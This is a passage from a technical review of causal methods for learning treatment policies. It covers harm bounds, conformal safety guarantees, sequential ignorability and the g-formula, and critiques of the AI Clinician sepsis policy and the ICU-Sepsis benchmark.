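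They also doubt that researchers can combine the data in this way, because doing so requires the trial and the survey to describe the same kind of people. In the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, two sub-studies followed nearly identical protocols at different centres, yet outcomes for patients taking the same drug differed between the two. A trial and a survey of ordinary patients are likely to differ more.

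The argument for Mueller and Pearl's view is that the trial's average does not show a large and avoidable danger. A doctor who saw only the trial would treat all men and women the same. The survey is a reason to look for a marker that identifies the men the drug would kill, and Mueller and Pearl calculate that withholding the drug from those men would raise survival to 70 per cent.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the data already contain a marker, namely what each man would choose. The drug lowers survival from 70 per cent to zero among men who would avoid it and raises it from zero to 70 per cent among men who would take it. These are ordinary average effects, and letting each man choose gives 70 per cent survival. Sarvet and Stensrud prove more generally that, when both sides use the same trial and observational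 data, the bounds show that the treatment harms someone exactly when the average effect is harmful in at least one of the two intention groups.

This refutes the claim that only the joint distribution can expose a harmful treatment. But a decision-maker who gives extra weight to harm still cannot learn from it how many people the treatment harms. Another of Mueller and Pearl's examples isolates this disagreement. In a trial, 10 per cent of patients die with or without a drug that relieves pain. The drug may affect nobody's survival, or it may save 10 per cent and kill another 10 per cent. Mueller and Pearl expect the second possibility to frighten patients who do not urgently need pain relief. But under both possibilities, a patient who knows nothing more has a 10 per cent chance of dying, with or without the drug. The possibilities differ for that patient only if dying because of the drug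 is worse than dying for lack of it, and no data can settle whether it is.

For those who do give harm extra weight, Watson and Beckers show that the bounds on the share harmed are more useful than Dawid and Senn suggest. If the average effect is 0.28 and harm counts three times, treatment is justified whenever the share harmed is below 0.28/2 = 0.14. Dawid and Senn give an example in which the share could be anything from 0 to 0.12, as evidence that the data leave it undetermined, but every value in that range leads to the same decision. In Watson and Beckers's own example, the upper bound is 0.16, which leaves the decision open, but their weaker form of monotonicity lowers it to 0.115.

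Their approach can count a useless treatment as harmful when outcomes are partly random. Suppose every patient has a 50 per cent chance of recovery with or without a pill. By chance alone, 25 per cent of patients would recover without the pill but not with it, and the pill counts as harming them. Watson and Beckers suggest using this background level of harm as a guide when choosing λ.

### Conformal policy learning

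Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, limit the share harmed directly. If a treatment helps 60 per cent of a group and harms 40 per cent equally badly, a policy that maximises the average treats everyone. Their method instead lets the decision-maker set a limit α and guarantees, for a new person with characteristics X:

P( π̂(X) = 1 and Y(1) < Y(0) ) ≤ α

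The method selects records of people whom the treatment might harm. With a yes-or-no outcome, the treatment harms a person who would do badly with it and well without it. Anyone who was treated and did badly, or went untreated and did well, is therefore a possible case of harm. This group includes everyone the treatment would harm, along with many people it would not.

The analyst ranks people by how promising treatment looks, using a model fitted to separate data. For each new person, the method calculates:

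p = (1 + possible cases of harm ranked at least as high) / (1 + number of comparison records)

The method treats the person if p ≤ α. With 999 comparison records and α = 0.05, it would treat someone with 39 such cases at or above them (p = 0.04), but not someone with 60. A poor model makes the method treat the wrong people, or too few, but the guarantee still holds.

To avoid needless caution, the method takes its comparison records at each X from the action with fewer possible cases of harm. Among high-risk customers, 50 per cent of those with a discount left and 30 per cent of those without one stayed, so the method would use the customers without a discount. With good models and many records, it achieves the highest average outcome of any policy that keeps the largest possible share harmed below α.

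Guarding against that worst case can lose the firm many customers. Discounting every high-risk customer might harm 0.5 × 0.30 = 15 per cent of all customers. With α = 0.05, the firm could discount at most a third of them, and would keep about 63 per cent of its customers instead of 70. If the discount in fact harms nobody, the firm gives up those 7 points without preventing any harm.

The guarantee only limits harm as a share of everyone, including people the policy leaves untreated. With α = 0.05, a policy that treated 5 per cent of people and harmed all of them would comply. Because the probability is an average over possible data sets and new people, most of the harm could also fall on one subgroup. Harm means doing worse than without treatment, so the guarantee does not cover people the policy leaves untreated who would have benefited from treatment.

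In a randomised experiment with known propensities, the guarantee holds exactly for any sample size if new people come from the same population, the outcome is yes-or-no and one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. For observational records, it holds only approximately, in large samples, and requires ignorability and a good model of either the propensities or the outcomes. In the firm's second world, the method would give an upper bound of 30 per cent on the share of high-risk customers harmed by a discount. Combining the records with a trial would show that the true share is between 8 and 46 per cent.

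## Repeated decisions over time

So far the firm has made one decision per customer and then observed who stayed. A doctor in intensive care adjusts treatment every few hours, and each choice depends on how the patient responded to the last one. Each potential outcome is then defined for a sequence of actions. With two decisions, Y(a₁, a₂) is the outcome under a₁ followed by a₂. A policy maps the history at each step to the next action. The history contains the initial characteristics, the earlier actions and everything else recorded since the start.

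### The assumptions for a course of actions

Sequential ignorability means that at every step, among units with the same recorded history, the action taken is independent of all later potential results, including intermediate measurements and the final outcome. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, note that researchers often rely on this assumption without stating it. In a hospital, the assumption requires the database to contain every relevant fact the doctors acted on at each bedside visit, not only at admission.

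Overlap must hold at every step. Given any history the policy could produce, every action the policy might take next must have had a positive propensity.

Consistency means that a unit's recorded results at each step equal its potential results under the course of actions it received. The timing of an action is therefore part of its definition. If the records contain only four-hour totals, a litre of fluid given in twenty minutes and a litre given over four hours count as the same action, although patients may respond differently to them.

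### The two-step formula

Suppose that three months before the managers' decisions, the firm tossed a coin for each of its 1,000 customers and gave 500 of them an early discount. Of those 500, 400 were at low risk three months later, compared with 100 of the other 500. The managers then looked only at each customer's risk group and made the decisions in the original table. Stay rates depended only on the risk group and the later discount.

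Risk is now a result of the first action and a reason for the second. Let L be the risk group. The value of a course of actions is:

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = E[ Y(a₁, a₂) | A₁ = a₁ ] (first action ignorable)

= Σₗ P(L = l | A₁ = a₁) E[ Y(a₁, a₂) | A₁ = a₁, L = l ] (averaging over L)

= Σₗ P(L = l | A₁ = a₁) E[ Y(a₁, a₂) | A₁ = a₁, L = l, A₂ = a₂ ] (second action ignorable)

= Σₗ P(L = l | A₁ = a₁) E[ Y | A₁ = a₁, L = l, A₂ = a₂ ] (consistency)

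If the firm had recorded other characteristics before the first decision, it would apply the formula within each group sharing the same characteristics and average the results. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (Dawid and Constantinou, 2013) gives the formula for any number of steps and credits it to James Robins (1986).

With an early discount and no later one, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78. With no discount at all, it gives 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.42. The early discount therefore keeps 36 more customers in every 100.

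Ordinary adjustment compares customers in the same risk group and then averages over the two groups, which are equally large. It finds no effect:

| Course of actions | Two-step formula | Ordinary adjustment for risk | No adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early discount only | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| No discount | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Difference | 0.36 | 0 | 0.26 |

The early discount works by moving customers into the low-risk group, and ordinary adjustment for risk removes that effect. Leaving risk out doesn't help, because the managers used risk to decide who got the later discount. The two-step formula compares outcomes with and without the later discount within each risk group, then weights the groups by their shares after the first action.

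If unrecorded dissatisfaction also raises risk and makes customers leave, risk is a collider, and ordinary adjustment can make the early discount look harmful. The two-step formula is still correct, provided dissatisfaction affected the managers' decisions only through risk.

The firm finds the best policy by working backwards from the second step, where it should discount only high-risk customers, as before. If it follows that rule, the stay rate is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82 with the early discount and 0.58 without it, so the firm should offer the early discount.

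### Shrinking overlap and growing bias

The weighting formula extends to sequences of decisions, but a record's weight is the product of the weights at each step. If two actions are equally likely at each of ten steps, only one record in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 follows any given sequence of actions. A file of 100,000 patients would contain about 98 such records. Requiring every propensity to be at least 0.1 does little to prevent this shortage, because ten steps at that minimum can leave one matching record in ten billion.

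Hidden confounding accumulates in the same way. Namkoong and colleagues construct a case in which the actions have no effect and half of all units have a good outcome. At each step, units that will do well have higher odds of treatment than the others. Suppose their odds are twice as high, with a 59 per cent chance of treatment against 41 per cent for the others. After one decision, 59 per cent of treated units have a good outcome. After ten, units that will do well are 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to have been treated at every step, so always treating appears to give a good outcome 97 per cent of the time.

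Because of this growth, Namkoong and colleagues study cases where hidden factors affect only one decision, at a known time. Their example is the first decision about antibiotics for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An emergency physician told them that unrecorded conditions such as undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics. The researchers assume that later treatment follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In a simulation, their bounds showed that starting antibiotics was better as long as hidden factors could change the odds of treatment by a factor of less than 5.6. With a simpler bound, the limit was 1.75. The result is of little use if doctors keep using unrecorded information after the first decision.

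Policies that differ only slightly from past behaviour avoid part of the overlap problem. Ying, Zhao and Xu's *Incremental Causal Effect for Time to Treatment Initialization* (2024) studies policies that multiply the rate at which people start a treatment. If the rate doubles, no record receives a weight above two, and the method doesn't require that everyone could have started at every moment. But it assumes that the starting time depends only on information recorded at the outset, so it does not handle patients who start because their condition has worsened.

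### The AI Clinician

Doctors treating sepsis must repeatedly decide how much to give of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to learn these decisions from hospital records. They built their system, the AI Clinician, from 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units.

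The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps and used 48 variables to sort patients into 750 states. They grouped the doses of each drug into five levels, which gave 25 possible actions. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times, and then found the policy with the highest expected reward. The reward was 100 points for survival and minus 100 for death.

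On the test data, Komorowski and colleagues estimated a value of 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. If we ignore the small discount they applied to later rewards, these values correspond to death rates of about 8 and 22 per cent. Such a large improvement is a reason for suspicion, since the paper reports that all attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, while the doctors used them 17 per cent of the time. Patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate.

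*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had already described several problems with this kind of analysis. The team, which included three of the AI Clinician's creators, learned a similar policy from the same Boston database. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received the treatments the policy recommended at every step. These patients were also unusual, staying for an average of 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

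Rare actions also distorted what the algorithm learned. Very sick patients usually receive aggressive treatment and often die, and almost none in the records went untreated. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for them, because an action with hardly any records looked better than one with known bad results.

A low death rate among patients who received the recommended doses does not show that the recommendations are good. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never gave either drug. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, so a large gap between the actual and recommended dose often just means that the patient was very sick.

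Some reasons for treatment are hard to recover from a database. Doctors may withdraw treatment they consider futile, a decision that does not aim at survival. Komorowski and colleagues therefore excluded patients whose vasopressors had stopped by the end of the data and who died within 24 hours. Because this rule excludes patients based partly on their outcome, it can make stopping vasopressors look safer than it was. The system also had some laboratory results before the doctors did, because the database records when a sample was taken, not when the result arrived.

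Russell Jeter and colleagues criticised the study in 2019, partly because giving no drugs often appeared better than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this estimate is based on the healthiest patients, since only they received no drugs. They argued that the same bias could not explain their own result, because their policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do. Their reply answers one objection but doesn't rule out other hidden differences between patients.

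The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. This is evidence of overlap at a single step. If doctors chose the recommended action 5 per cent of the time at each of just three steps, one patient in 8,000 would receive it at all three.

Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device and called for prospective testing. Later studies examined how doctors respond to such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) tested how the AI Clinician's suggestions affected prescribing decisions in 24 patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) combined a retrospective evaluation of a newer model with a survey. Scenarios and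 surveys can show whether advice changes what doctors prescribe, but they can't show whether those changes save lives.

### Which comparisons a benchmark can support

Researchers also compare sepsis policies on ICU-Sepsis, a simulated hospital built from the same Boston records. It has 713 patient states and 25 actions, but only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations occurred more than 20 times in the records. For the rest, the simulation uses assumed outcomes. By default, a rarely recorded action has the average effect of the well-recorded actions in that state. In an alternative setting, the patient dies after such an action.

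In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026), this choice changes the survival rate of a policy that picks treatments at random from 0.780 under the default to 0.008 under the alternative. The survival rate of the doctors' policy falls from 0.782 to 0.416, because about 48 per cent of simulated stays under it include at least one rarely recorded action.

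The paper proposes reporting an interval for each policy. The lower bound comes from assuming death, and it holds whatever the true effects are. The upper bound comes from the default, and it holds if rare actions are no better than the average of the common ones. If the benchmark's other estimates are right, one policy is certain to beat another when its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound.

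The best policy that uses only well-recorded actions has a value of 0.875. If there is no hidden benefit, the doctors' value is at most 0.782, so this policy is better. Without that assumption, the upper bound on the doctors' value is 0.892, so we can't tell which is better.

Most comparisons that involve rare actions are open in this sense. Only 6.6 per cent can be settled without the assumption, compared with 46.3 per cent with it. If we allow a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit, the 46.3 per cent falls to 24.9 per cent.

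Alif and colleagues checked their method on a sepsis simulator where they knew the truth. When they used the exact effects of the well-recorded actions, none of the 152,237 comparisons the method settled was wrong. An error was mathematically impossible in 110,330 of these, so only the other 41,907, which relied on the assumption of no hidden benefit, tested the method. When they estimated the effects from simulated records, as would be necessary in a real benchmark, 10.6 per cent of the settled comparisons were wrong.

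The intervals do not protect against hidden confounding either. In a separate test, hiding patients' diabetes status from the benchmark raised the error rate from 7.5 to 43.7 per cent. A settled comparison on ICU-Sepsis is therefore a result about the benchmark, and the paper says that such results are not clinical evidence.

### Following the doctor, then switching

Even a policy learned from a perfect sequential experiment can do worse than doctors, who may notice symptoms or frailty that the experiment did not record. In *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) propose following the doctor's choices until a chosen time, which can differ between patients, and then switching to a learned rule. The rule uses the recorded history, the doctor's earlier choices and the choice the doctor would make at the moment of switching, much as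 a policy for a single decision can use a manager's intended action.

As with a single decision, the best such policy does at least as well on average as either current care, which never switches, or the best rule based on recorded history alone, which switches at the start.

Asking doctors for their preferred treatment at every step could produce a still better policy than switching once, but it raises two problems that switching once avoids. Doctors have little reason to think carefully about what they would have done once an algorithm makes the decisions. Learning the policy would also require learning how their preferences change after the algorithm overrules them.

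The proposal requires consistency, and every treatment must have had some chance of being given at each step, given the history and the doctor's earlier choices. It does not require sequential ignorability for those choices, but we then need another way to learn how patients would fare after the switch. Ordinary records combined with an ordinary sequential trial are not enough. To evaluate a switch at the second step, we need to compare second treatments among patients whose first treatment the doctor chose. But the trial randomises both treatments, and in the records the doctor chose both.

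Laurendeau and colleagues therefore suggest a trial in which patients receive usual care until a random draw moves them into randomised treatment. An analyst with only observational records needs further assumptions, such as that a valid instrument exists at each step.

In a simulation of back-pain treatment, where higher scores are better, usual care scored 9.80, the history-based rule 9.88 and the switching policy 10.10. When hidden factors altered the effects of treatment in a different way, the scores were 8.64, 10.55 and 11.23. A similar switch took place in a 1998 trial of computer dosing for blood-thinning drugs. Doctors chose the doses for 79 per cent of the computer group during the first three weeks, until the program had enough history. That group's blood-clotting measurements were closer to target than those of patients whose doses doctors chose throughout, although the trial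 did not test whether three weeks was the best time to switch.

The new trial design doesn't solve the overlap problem. With ten decisions between two options, it has 2,047 arms, compared with 1,024 in an ordinary sequential trial, even before patients are divided by their characteristics. A hospital could realistically test only a few decisions and switching times.
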